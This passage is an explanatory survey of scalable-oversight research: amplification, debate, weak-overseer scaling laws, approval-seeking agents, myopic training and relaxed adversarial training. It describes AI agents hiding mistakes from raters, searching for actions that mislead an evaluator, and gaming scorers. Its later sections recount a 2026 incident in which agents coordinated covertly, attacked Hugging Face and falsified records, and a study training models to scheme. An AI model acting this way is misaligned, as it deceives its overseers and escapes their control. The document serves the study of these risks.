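2. A successor proposes an action. Hugh divides the question of how good it is into smaller questions, hands them to the copies, and uses their answers to decide on a rating.
3. Training makes the successor more likely to take actions that Hugh rates highly.
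4. Copies of the successor replace the old copies, and the loop starts again.

If the successor proposes a caterer for a wedding, one copy can read the cancellation terms, another can look up the hygiene record, and a third can write to former customers. Each copy is less capable than the successor, but Hugh has many of them and only has to judge the successor's proposal rather than devise one. The hope is that Hugh and the copies together remain more capable than the successor, even after it surpasses Hugh alone.

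*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version of this loop called approval-based amplification. It trains a model M to maximize the approval of Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. M gets its whole reward for an answer at once, as in MONA, so the training can be myopic. M can stand in for the human when it is confident. Hubinger combines the method with a separate safeguard, training against unacceptable behaviour on unseen inputs.

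### Copying the overseer or winning approval

Developers could instead train M to give the answer that Amp(M) would give, which Hubinger calls imitative amplification. Suppose Hugh can consult ten copies of the model for each question. The first trained model imitates Hugh with ten untrained helpers. Each later model imitates Hugh consulting ten copies of the previous one, so the third imitates the work of 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 people. With unlimited data, computing power and training, this process leads to an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The case for its safety is that developers can choose the people in the tree and tell them how to behave.

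Approval-based amplification leads to a different tree, in which people alternate with models. Each model is trained to win the approval of a person who consults the previous model. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that this tree is safe, because any of the models might be gaming the approval it was trained on.

The two methods can favour different answers to the same question. The numbers here are illustrative.

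| Answer | Rating from Hugh and the copies | Real merit |
|---|---|---|
| What they would have written themselves | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A better idea, which they recognize as better | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A convincing idea that fails in practice | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Imitation trains the model to give the answer with merit 0.70. Training on approval can lead it to the better idea, but if the model discovers the convincing failure, training favours that instead. Hubinger notes that developers would soon notice if such ideas failed quickly. If the ideas took years to fail, approval-based training could look like the better method for a long time.

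He also worries that rewarding a model for winning Hugh's approval, which gives it an incentive to fool him, might make it more likely to hide facts or disguise its internal workings when Hugh inspects them. But this training could also teach the model to give Hugh more useful information, and copies of it would then make better assistants in the next round.

One remedy is to have the person decide on their own answer before seeing the model's, and to base approval on how close the two are. The model's answer then can't influence the standard it is judged by. But it also gets no extra approval for being better than the person's, and Hubinger observes that this version may lead back to HCH.

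### The diamond and the two boxes

The loop needs informed oversight, meaning the overseer must know whatever the agent knows that bears on the action. In Christiano's example of a diamond in one of two boxes, suppose Arthur notices that box A is heavier and concludes that it has an 80% chance of holding the diamond. If Hugh has the same evidence and enough time to think, he can rate A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and Arthur will make the best choice his evidence allows. Hugh needs Arthur's knowledge "and nothing more", as Christiano puts it, so he doesn't have to know where the diamond is.

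Even this demand can be hard to meet. If Hugh doesn't know about the weight, and a scratch on B makes him think B has a 60% chance of holding the diamond, he will give B the higher rating. Arthur will then take B, even though Arthur's own evidence implies that this lowers his chance of success from 80% to 20%. Hugh could accept this as a drawback of a cautious system.

Suppose Arthur can see that the stone in box A is glass, while Hugh sees only that it sparkles. Hugh gives A a high rating, and training on that rating teaches Arthur to choose glass that looks like diamond. The same could happen with a caterer whose menu impresses Hugh, if the successor has worked out that the firm is about to go bankrupt and Hugh's copies haven't. The original worry about approval-seeking returns in these cases because the overseer lacks knowledge that the agent has.

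Asking Arthur what he knows may not be enough, even if he answers honestly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, counts the rules of thumb a system learns in training as part of what it knows, and compares them to unconscious biases that people can't put into words. An experienced buyer may sense that a supplier is unreliable without being able to say why, and a network trained on millions of contracts could have learned many rules of this kind.

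Christiano suggested several ways to keep Hugh informed. Developers could give Hugh enough time and resources to study Arthur's reasoning, or let several instances of Hugh follow it as it develops and pass on what they learn. They could also keep the reasoning understandable from the start by having Hugh approve only internal changes that Arthur can explain. Copies of the old Arthur can help with all of this, but the successor may have learned something in training that they did not.

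Hubinger raises a similar problem for imitative amplification. The overseer is always at least as strong as the systems the model learned to imitate, but the model may become stronger than those systems by finding a more compact way to do what they do. Even an overseer stronger than the model could miss a deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

Informed oversight also can't prevent harm that nobody foresees. The DeepMind report gives the example of an AI system that unknowingly designs a dangerously destructive new compound. Hugh could know everything the system knew and still approve. The report treats this as a mistake, which calls for other precautions such as testing. It considers informed oversight tractable in principle, because the reasons for a misaligned output lie within the system, but leaves open whether it will work in practice. Current methods such as RLHF might be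 largely sufficient, or people might be unable to oversee a system with superhuman abilities.

### A hundred small answers

Dividing a judgement into small questions makes each one easier, but also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose Hugh's verdict on a long contract depends on 100 answers from the copies, and the verdict is right only if all of them are. If each answer is independently right 99% of the time, all 100 are right with probability

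0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

To be 99% sure of the verdict, Hugh would need answers that are wrong only about one time in 10,000. He could try asking several copies each question and taking the majority answer.

| Who answers each question | Chance that an answer is wrong | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 37% |
| Majority of three independent copies | 0.03% | 97% |
| Majority of five independent copies | 0.001% | 99.9% |
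| Majority of copies that share half their errors | at least 0.5% | at most 61% |

The last row is probably closer to the truth, because copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes. If every copy misreads the same legal term, consulting more copies won't help. Hugh needs another way to find such errors, like asking the question differently, consulting a different model or checking the answer against real-world evidence.

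Errors can also build up from one round of the loop to the next. Suppose Hugh uses three independent copies per question, so that 97% of his verdicts are right, and the successor learns to be right 97% of the time on questions of every size. In the next round, only about 77% of the verdicts will be right, and in the round after that almost none. With three copies, the system avoids getting worse only if each copy is wrong less than about once in 300 answers. With five copies, it can tolerate an error rate of about 3%. Error correction therefore has to make the verdicts at least as reliable as the answers that went into them, or each generation will be worse than the last.

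The calculation is pessimistic in some ways. The successor will probably find small questions easier than the whole verdict, and many verdicts can still be right despite a few wrong answers, since misreading one clause rarely makes a good contract look bad. But the calculation is optimistic in assuming that errors occur at random. If the successor can choose what to put in the contract, it may learn to put the flaw where the copies are likely to miss it.

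### Debate and the hidden flaw

In debate, the overseer's assistants are two AI systems that take opposite sides of a question, and a human judge decides which has won. The debaters divide the dispute into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long program. One debater writes it, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is in use. The judge can look this up without having read the program.

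The judge needs only one correct answer instead of 100, as long as the honest debater can find the false claim. A dishonest debater can prevent the honest one from finding it by dividing an easy question into very hard pieces. Both debaters may know that one of the 100 claims is false, but if neither can tell which, an opponent who challenges one at random has a 1% chance of picking it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, which suggests that debaters may learn the trick without being taught.

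Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules, under which the critic no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach something the judge can check.

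Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion that depends on 100 claims. One of the claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a probability of 99%. If the claims are treated as independent, the argument then has only a 37% chance of being sound. Bob wins because Alice doesn't know which of his probabilities to dispute.

The paper proves that Bob can do this against any dishonest Alice, on average, without much more computation than she uses. It also proves that an honest Alice can win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't much affect the conclusion. An argument that needs 100 true claims is not stable, because lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's probability to 37%. Bob could defeat it even if every claim were true. An argument that needs any two of three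 independent claims is much more stable, since the conclusion is 99% likely even if each claim is only 95% likely. Similarly, an honest programmer would provide enough overlapping tests that doubt about one wouldn't matter.

If the only arguments Alice can find for a true conclusion are unstable, the judge will reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because their protocol can't tell true conclusions from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. They also think people should distrust arguments that depend on very precise combinations of imprecise judgements. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of their main theorem. The results are purely theoretical, and they assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. If Hugh is wrong about that question, the debaters will learn to steer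 towards it.

### How far a weaker overseer can keep up

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be than the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent this, and calculated how well each model played each role. They used Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

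1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. The team then compared these results with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies.

The slopes differed greatly between games. In the debate game, two models argued over a question for three rounds, and a third judged the transcript without access to any source text. More capable judges did better on three of the four question sets. On the set the paper reports in most detail, more capable debaters were no better at beating the judge. Engels and colleagues found this promising. In another game, one model hid a malicious flaw in a program and another looked for it. More capable attackers won more often, mostly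 because more of their flaws worked. They were no better at getting a working flaw past the inspector. More capable inspectors did only slightly better than less capable ones.

Engels and colleagues used these measurements to estimate what would happen in a chain like Christiano's loop, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Shorter steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but oversight has to succeed at every step. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The table applies the formula above to two such cases.

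| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% × 76% = 58% | 24% × 24% = 6% |
| 4 | 85% four times = 52% | 36% four times = 2% |

Adding steps helps only if overseeing is easier than deceiving for systems of equal ability, and even then too many steps reduce the chance of success. For the real games, the researchers chose the best number of steps and estimated the following chances of success with a gap of 400 points.

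| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players and vote them out | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Keep a working hidden flaw from getting through | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. None of these rates would be acceptable for a system that could do serious harm, and the estimates fall further as the gap grows.

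These figures are also rough. The team tested only single steps and calculated the results of longer chains by assuming that the steps were independent and that the fitted lines would continue for stronger models. The models, which included GPT-4o, were prompted to act deceptively, and none learned from an overseer's ratings. Except in debate, where each debater could expose the other's errors, the overseers had little of the help that Hugh gets from his copies. The figures are therefore a reason to doubt that a chain of overseers will work automatically, but they don't measure how well amplification would work. Engels and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments found that interacting with a stronger model can improve a judge's accuracy.

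### When the overseer gets tired

In most calculations of this kind, the overseer's ability is fixed, but people get tired and lose skills they don't use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. People who use agents to write programs have to approve one request after another, and many stop paying close attention. They also get less practice at programming, so they become worse at noticing when the agent does it badly.

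If developers train a system on a tired overseer's approvals, oversight could keep getting worse. The overseer may accept any plan with a fluent explanation, so training would favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These would make it even harder for the overseer to stay alert.

Suppose an agent can present either a careful plan or a slick one that leaves out a serious risk. These numbers are illustrative.

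| | Alert Hugh approves | Tired Hugh approves |
|---|---|---|
| Careful plan | 90% | 70% |
| Slick plan | 30% | 90% |

If Hugh is tired for a share f of his reviews, he approves the careful plan with probability 0.9 − 0.2f and the slick one with probability 0.3 + 0.6f. Training favours the slick plan once f is above 75%. If reading slick plans also makes Hugh less attentive, f will rise, and training will not push the agent back towards careful plans.

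Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and haven't measured it in a working system. They cite evidence for parts of it, including studies in which people preferred sycophantic models and gave favourable ratings to conversations that had left them with a less accurate view of reality. One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to use search engines with suitable caution. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often partway through a multi-step plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

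Some of their remedies would suit an amplified overseer. Developers could plant known errors in the agent's proposals and give Hugh a rest when he starts to miss them. They could have him record his view before seeing the agent's recommendation, much as in Hubinger's version of approval that leads back to HCH. They could also check whether he is spending less time on each review while approving just as often. But employers could use this sort of monitoring to watch their staff, and overseers might learn to look attentive when they aren't.

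Developers have more control over Hugh's fatigue in training than in everyday use, because they can have him review randomly chosen decisions and give him plenty of time for each. But assistance may still make him less attentive than the copies helping him, because if they are usually right, he will be tempted to accept their summaries without reading further.

### What small questions leave out

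In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, doubted that an overseer divided into small pieces would keep the judgement that made the human worth consulting. He used "corrigibility" to mean, roughly, being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control.

Dai compares being helpful to translating. A skilled translator knows far more than they can explain, and can use this knowledge only when they see a whole sentence in context. If someone cuts the sentence into words and gives each word to a different helper, much of the knowledge is lost. Dai thinks people's sense of how to be helpful works the same way. People form a picture of the user, notice when a request is ambiguous, and weigh what the user asked for against what the user cares about, mostly without knowing how they do it. Helpers who see only fragments of a task would take requests too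 literally and wouldn't notice that they had misunderstood.

Christiano wanted to show Hugh small pieces of the task rather than the whole, because a long or strange input has more room for something that distorts the reader's judgement. But Hugh can apply what he knows only to familiar kinds of question, and the pieces may be too small to be familiar. Dai saw the same dilemma if the AI tried to learn about helpfulness from people outside the system, since large questions could corrupt those people and small ones wouldn't draw out what they know. He saw no clear way for the AI to learn corrigibility safely.

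Christiano agreed that small pieces would lose some abilities, and had himself called the result an "impoverished overseer". But he thought Dai was asking too much of corrigibility. Dai's example was an AI that is told to make money and hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano considered this incompetence, which a competent agent would probably avoid. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would stop it. He thought developers had a better chance of ruling out such behaviour than misunderstandings, because an AI has to do something specific to prevent correction but can misunderstand someone through ignorance alone.

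Christiano therefore hoped to begin with a simple core of reasoning that never works against correction, even when amplified. This core could be poor at understanding users at first and improve as the loop continued. Dai later added a note to his post saying he had used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano, which settled part of the dispute. But he still thought that an AI much worse than a typical person at understanding its user would either refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano replied that understanding the user was only one of many things that affect an assistant's safety, and that an AI of roughly human ability might not be worse at it.

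Another participant suggested that AI researchers could spend a long time preparing instructions to help people handle small questions well. Dai objected that if people only carried out the instructions, they would be acting as "human transistors", and developers might as well write the procedure as a program. The reply was that people answering even rather small questions could do much more than a hand-written program. More importantly, the right procedure might be far too slow to run directly, and amplification could turn it into a system fast enough to compete with others.

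Christiano also accepted that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, since a large organization can behave badly even if everyone in it means well. Suppose Hugh asks one helper for the fastest way to make the user toast, and the helper suggests something that removes the user's ability to interfere. If Hugh passes on only the method, perhaps nobody else will notice the problem. Christiano's solution is to ask for the method's advantages and disadvantages as well, so that each helper considers them while planning. The DeepMind report describes a similar danger in dividing up tasks. Systems working on small parts may lack information about the purpose of the whole, and those that combine the answers may lack information about how reliable the answers are. The report compares this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where senior managers had not taken engineers' low-level concerns seriously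 enough.

Christiano called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that nobody had yet defined corrigibility precisely or found a training method that they believed would ensure it. He hoped that experiments would show which ways of dividing up complex tasks work and where they allow harmful plans, well before anyone built a very powerful system. Dai wanted to know how helpful an amplified but impoverished overseer could become, and whether that would be enough for people to choose its AI over less careful competitors.

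## Whether the agent wants approval or does what is approved

Even with good assistants, Hugh can't be sure what Arthur has learned to pursue from Hugh's ratings. After a thousand honest bookings, Arthur may care about honest dealing, or he may want high ratings and have found that honesty is the surest way to get them. "Want" here describes a learned motive and implies nothing about feelings.

### Two Arthurs with the same record

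Imagine two versions of Arthur with equally good records. The approval-seeking Arthur does whatever he expects Hugh to rate highly. The conscientious Arthur does the kinds of thing Hugh approves of, such as owning up to mistakes and asking before he spends money, but he doesn't do them for the rating. Both keep Hugh's accounts, and both accidentally pay a caterer's deposit twice.

| Situation | Approval-seeking Arthur | Conscientious Arthur |
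|---|---|---|
| Hugh will check the bank statement | Reports the mistake | Reports the mistake |
| Hugh will read only Arthur's summary | Leaves the mistake out | Reports the mistake |
| Nobody will rate the summary | Has no reason to report it | Reports the mistake |
| Hugh now prefers short reports to long ones | Switches at once | May keep writing long ones until someone corrects him |

As long as Hugh checks the statements, he can't tell the two Arthurs apart. When he stops checking, his ratings make matters worse. He gives the higher rating to the Arthur who hid the second payment, because a summary that mentions no mistake looks better than one that does.

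The approval-seeking Arthur has the advantage of adapting when Hugh changes his mind. An agent with a fixed set of good habits would lose some of that flexibility, which Christiano valued.

### The search for misleading actions

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that nobody should build an agent whose aim is to get high evaluations. He imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and can choose what he cares about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing things that she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. In the second case, he has a reason to look for anything that would impress her, whether or not it involves work, and he finds more such things as he becomes cleverer.

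He doesn't need to tamper with her judgement or her records, because he can search for plans that would fool his mental model of her. For the same reason, idealizing the overseer doesn't remove the problem. Turner's argument applies even if a plan is evaluated by what Albert Einstein would say after thinking about it for a while.

Suppose one possible action in a million fools Hugh, who would give it a rating of 1, while the best honest action would get 0.9. If Arthur considers N actions at random, the chance that at least one of them is misleading is

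1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

| Actions considered | Chance of meeting a misleading one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Arthur takes the action with the highest rating, so if his search finds a misleading action, he takes it. If Hugh improved until only one action in a billion fooled him, a search of ten million actions would have about a 1% chance of finding a misleading one. But a search of ten billion would again be almost certain to find one.

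A capable approval-seeker would also be better than a random search at finding proposals that fool Hugh. If Arthur knows that Hugh skims long tables, he can concentrate on proposals that contain them. If one in a thousand of those fools Hugh, a search of only 100 has about a 9.5% chance of finding one that does.

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano wrote that if Arthur turned out smarter than Hugh expected, the only problem would be that Arthur couldn't use all of his intelligence to devise excellent plans. If Turner is right, an approval-seeking Arthur would use the extra intelligence to find Hugh's errors. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would fail to train an evaluator secure against an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident that they would fail even if the evaluator was reasonably smarter than the agent.

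Turner makes an exception for agents with few actions to choose from. Someone who rates only a handful of simple actions is unlikely to encounter one that exploits a flaw in their judgement. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects that a smart approval-directed agent will find seriously misleading ones. He also accepts that nothing can fool an evaluator that gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to everything else, but such an evaluator is no help with plans its designers couldn't have written themselves.

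A very wide search is dangerous even for an agent with better motives. One reader of Turner's essay observed that considering more plans makes him more likely to find an excellent unusual one, but also a terrible one that only seems excellent. Turner agrees that a child who cares about hard work can make such mistakes. For example, the child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. But unlike a child who cares only about evaluations, he has a reason to avoid such plans once he notices the risk, because he doesn't want to fool himself.

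### Where the better motive would come from

Rohin Shah agreed that the argument was important but didn't accept Turner's conclusion. He argued that somebody would have to give the conscientious agent its motives, using the same fallible human judgement. The mother in Turner's example might end up with a child who values difficult work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a trainer who wants an AI to make diamonds might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for it. The AI could then learn to make pictures, and use all its ability to do so.

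Shah also thought that an evaluator could have errors and still be safe, as long as the agent couldn't find and exploit them. A good evaluator would see both a plan and the reasoning behind it, and would reject any plan to make the agent much more capable without strengthening the evaluator too.

Shah doubted that only approval-seekers search for errors. An AI that really values diamonds might find a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities. It would then have to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, and its search for efficiency would keep producing borderline cases. Shah thought this AI would also have to protect its idea of a diamond from its own search. Turner replied that it would want to avoid errors in that idea, while an agent that cared about evaluations would seek them out.

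Turner also argued that motives can be imperfect without causing disaster. For example, a person's love for their mother changes from year to year but is still love. Shah answered that he was worried about wrong motives, not about good ones weakening. A motive to make pictures of diamonds could be wrong even if it were strong and stable.

Turner's argument is more convincing for an agent already at work. To train a conscientious Arthur, Hugh only has to judge well the actions he rates in training, perhaps 100,000 of them. If Arthur is approval-seeking, Hugh's judgement also has to withstand every search Arthur makes afterwards. But Shah's objection applies to the 100,000 training ratings, because if Hugh often rewards flattery, it becomes one of the kinds of thing he approves of. Turner guessed that he and Shah disagreed mostly about how hard it would be to instill good motives compared with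 a desire for good evaluations.

### Approval for each step of thought

Christiano had proposed an answer to this kind of problem in *Approval directed agents*. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to make many smaller decisions about what to calculate, remember or examine next. If he makes them by asking what would improve his predictions, he is internally goal-directed. Christiano suggested making these decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of it.

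An agent that does what Hugh would approve of could serve him better than one that maximized his approval. To find an action that Hugh would misjudge, Arthur would probably have to do something like list the phrases that make Hugh careless. Hugh would rate that step poorly, so Arthur would not take it. Arthur might still find a misleading action by accident, but he would not be looking for one. Christiano wrote that actions that exploit Hugh's errors don't bring "approval for approved reasons".

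Turner's alternative works similarly. His conscientious child decides what to think about next based on what he cares about, and has no reason to spend time imagining arguments designed to deceive him.

Internal decisions can also involve only a few options, which makes each decision less likely to include one that fools Hugh. Suppose Arthur chooses among ten calculations at a time, and one option in a million fools Hugh. Arthur would meet a misleading option about once in 100,000 choices, or about ten times in a million. Ten unrelated errors might do little harm, but they could add up if they all came from the same blind spot.

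Arthur can't check every step for Hugh's approval, because deciding whether Hugh would approve of moving a number in memory would itself require moving numbers, and each of those moves would need its own check. According to Christiano, the lowest-level steps happen because the program contains them or because Arthur is following a simple rule of thumb. Goal-directed agents don't consult their goals before every operation either. Someone can choose or refine the rules so that Hugh approves of their overall effect, even though Arthur doesn't think about approval each time he follows one.

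Developers would also need examples of approved thinking. Christiano noted that there is far more data showing that X leads to Y than showing that a user approves of X. But he thought approval could be easier to use for some small decisions. In his own programming, for example, he had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, using a rule that worked poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice, or to query him when its prediction was uncertain.

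Labelling the steps inside a large neural network is much harder, because Hugh would have to understand them first. This is the problem of informed oversight applied to Arthur's thinking. Christiano's argument also assumes that Hugh is coherent, so that a series of steps he approves of leads to behaviour he approves of.

### What good behaviour can't show

*Approval directed agents* explains why developers would have little control over an agent's internal decisions if they trained many agents and kept those that behaved best. They would have few examples of approval, and they should expect the winning agent's internals to be optimized for whatever measure they had used to select it. Today's training methods adjust a network's internal connections directly instead of choosing among finished agents, but ratings that depend only on behaviour still don't determine how the network produces that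 behaviour.

Suppose a developer thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that Arthur is conscientious rather than approval-seeking. After watching him work, the developer should update these odds by

new odds = old odds × P(record if conscientious) / P(record if approval-seeking).

If both kinds of Arthur would have produced the same record, the fraction is 1, so the odds remain 4 to 1 even after a million good results.

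A developer could learn more from cases where the two Arthurs would behave differently, but Hugh's ratings may favour the wrong Arthur in those cases. Suppose Arthur writes 10,000 reports, and 20 of them concern a mistake that Hugh can't detect. Hugh rates a report 1 if it hides the mistake and 0.6 if it admits it. The approval-seeking Arthur hides it and the other admits it, while both get the same ratings on everything else. The approval-seeking Arthur's average is then higher by 0.0008, so a developer who kept the agent with the best average would choose him.

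Developers could plant mistakes that the rater can't see and check whether Arthur reports them. This would show whether Arthur wants approval or does what is approved, unless Arthur could tell a planted mistake from a real one.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

One might expect an agent trained only on immediate approval to think only about immediate approval. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that this doesn't follow. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Someone can convert the approval into a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning:

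R = M(s, a) − γ · (the highest M available in s′).

An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards has the same best action in every situation as one that maximizes M one step at a time. Suppose γ is 1, Hugh's approval for calling a restaurant is 0.9, and the best next action would get 0.8 and end the task. The converted rewards are 0.1 for the call and 0.8 for the last action, which add up to 0.9, the approval for the call.

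Planning ahead may help the ordinary agent find the action with the highest total. Ngo argues that it may help the myopically trained agent just as much, because Hugh's approval depends on where an action will lead. So both could learn to make long-term plans. *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, or short-sighted thinking. It notes that deception can involve giving up reward now to get more later, which suggests that a short-sighted agent would not deceive. But it describes several ways an agent could still deceive even if its concern is limited to the present.

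Shah accepted that myopic training need not lead to myopic thinking, but he didn't think this made the training useless. He thought small errors in an ordinary reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval probably won't. He gave the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles instead of racing because its reward favoured circling. A person rating its actions would have disapproved. Ngo's conversion starts with good approval that somebody has already supplied, whereas developers who write a reward usually start with something much simpler.

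Ngo replied that approval for a very capable agent would have to take account of the same distant consequences as the reward. If Hugh approves of whatever he expects to yield the most berries, he will approve of gaining power when he expects it to yield more berries. Turner, defending approval two years before his essay on evaluations, argued that many separate judgements would have to favour a dangerous plan before the agent could carry it out. Ngo didn't think the judgements were separate, because the same expectation about the outcome would influence them all.

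Ngo also thought that an agent could manipulate a supervisor who judges its actions only by predicting their consequences. Suppose an AI writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book and reads the propaganda in the prediction. The propaganda slightly persuades the supervisor, who then rates the paragraph higher, and this reinforces the plan. If the supervisor can't predict the book in enough detail to be persuaded, Ngo argued, the predictions will also be too vague to train an agent for work that depends on small details, like building a rocket.

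This last step seems too strong. A publisher can often tell that an opening chapter is promising without imagining the rest word for word, and Farquhar and colleagues' theorem shows that an agent can improve on the expert who supplies its approval. But the danger is real when the prediction is very detailed. In the MONA loan experiment, the approval came from a frozen model that finished the task, and the agent learned to influence that model.

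Ngo preferred to add some myopic supervision to otherwise ordinary training. MONA's theorem doesn't conflict with his argument, since it covers only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues write that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. An approval-seeking Arthur could therefore keep his motive from earlier training and act on it over several steps, even if MONA never rewarded him for doing so.

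### Training on situations nobody can construct

Good ratings can't guarantee good motives, so Hubinger combines approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, someone looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to behave better on them, but this can't help with inputs that nobody can produce.

Suppose Arthur would steal Hugh's savings, but only after receiving a message with the bank's genuine digital signature confirming that Hugh had died. Testers can't forge the signature, so Arthur passes every test. The relaxed method lets them describe the situation without producing the message:

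1. An adversary, which may be another AI system, describes a kind of situation in which Arthur might do something unacceptable.
2. An overseer with tools for examining Arthur's network estimates how likely he would be to do it in such a situation.
3. Training adjusts Arthur to lower that estimate, while also rewarding him for ordinary good work.

The overseer might identify the internal activity that occurs when Arthur accepts a signature as genuine, then examine what he would do whenever that activity was present. Arthur would never steal in the tests, but the overseer might estimate a 30% chance that he would steal when that activity was present, which training could then correct.

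The overseer only has to recognize unacceptable behaviour, such as theft or preventing Hugh from shutting Arthur down, so the method doesn't require a complete definition of good behaviour. But the overseer must understand the network well enough to make the estimate, and training pushes that estimate, like other evaluations, in a favourable direction. Training could change Arthur's network so that the tools no longer detect the intention to steal, even though he still has it. Even if the method works, Arthur might still want high ratings and only reject the worst ways of getting them.

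### Agents that studied their scorer

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) cites several reports from 2025 and 2026 which found that reinforcement learning can lead models to reason about how a task is rewarded, graded or overseen, and to treat rules as means to their own ends. Paying attention to scoring doesn't by itself reveal a motive. A student, for example, may read the marking scheme to get more marks or to find out what the question means.

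A much larger example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

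Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required data without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject data obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool this check or alter the record. As far as the investigators knew, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

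The agents were therefore responding to an imagined evaluator, much as Turner's child responds to a mental model of his mother. This is consistent with wanting a passing score. But a reader of one investigator's essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and found it useful to influence the evaluator. On an impossible task, an agent that wanted to pass might behave the same way as one that wanted to be counted as having finished.

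Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain by a desire for high scores of their own. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own task, to gain information for the group. They may have wanted the group to succeed, or taken on the roles that other agents assigned them. Some agents also worked together on intended solutions, although they had no permission to cooperate.

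The investigators had about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning, which may not show everything that caused an action. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records examined. The agents that joined the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and most often ones with impossible tasks, so their behaviour can't show what the others wanted.

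The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents in training, so it can't show whether training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. An automated scorer judged the agents' results, so the incident is a warning about agents that focus on how they are scored, but not a test of approval given by an informed overseer.

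### Behaving differently when watched

An agent can also seek approval as a means to something else. To study this possibility, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues first trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, on about 11,000 artificial documents meant to make it value helping as many people as possible over time and treat rules as means to an end. It also learned how monitoring works, but none of its training examples showed it behaving differently when watched.

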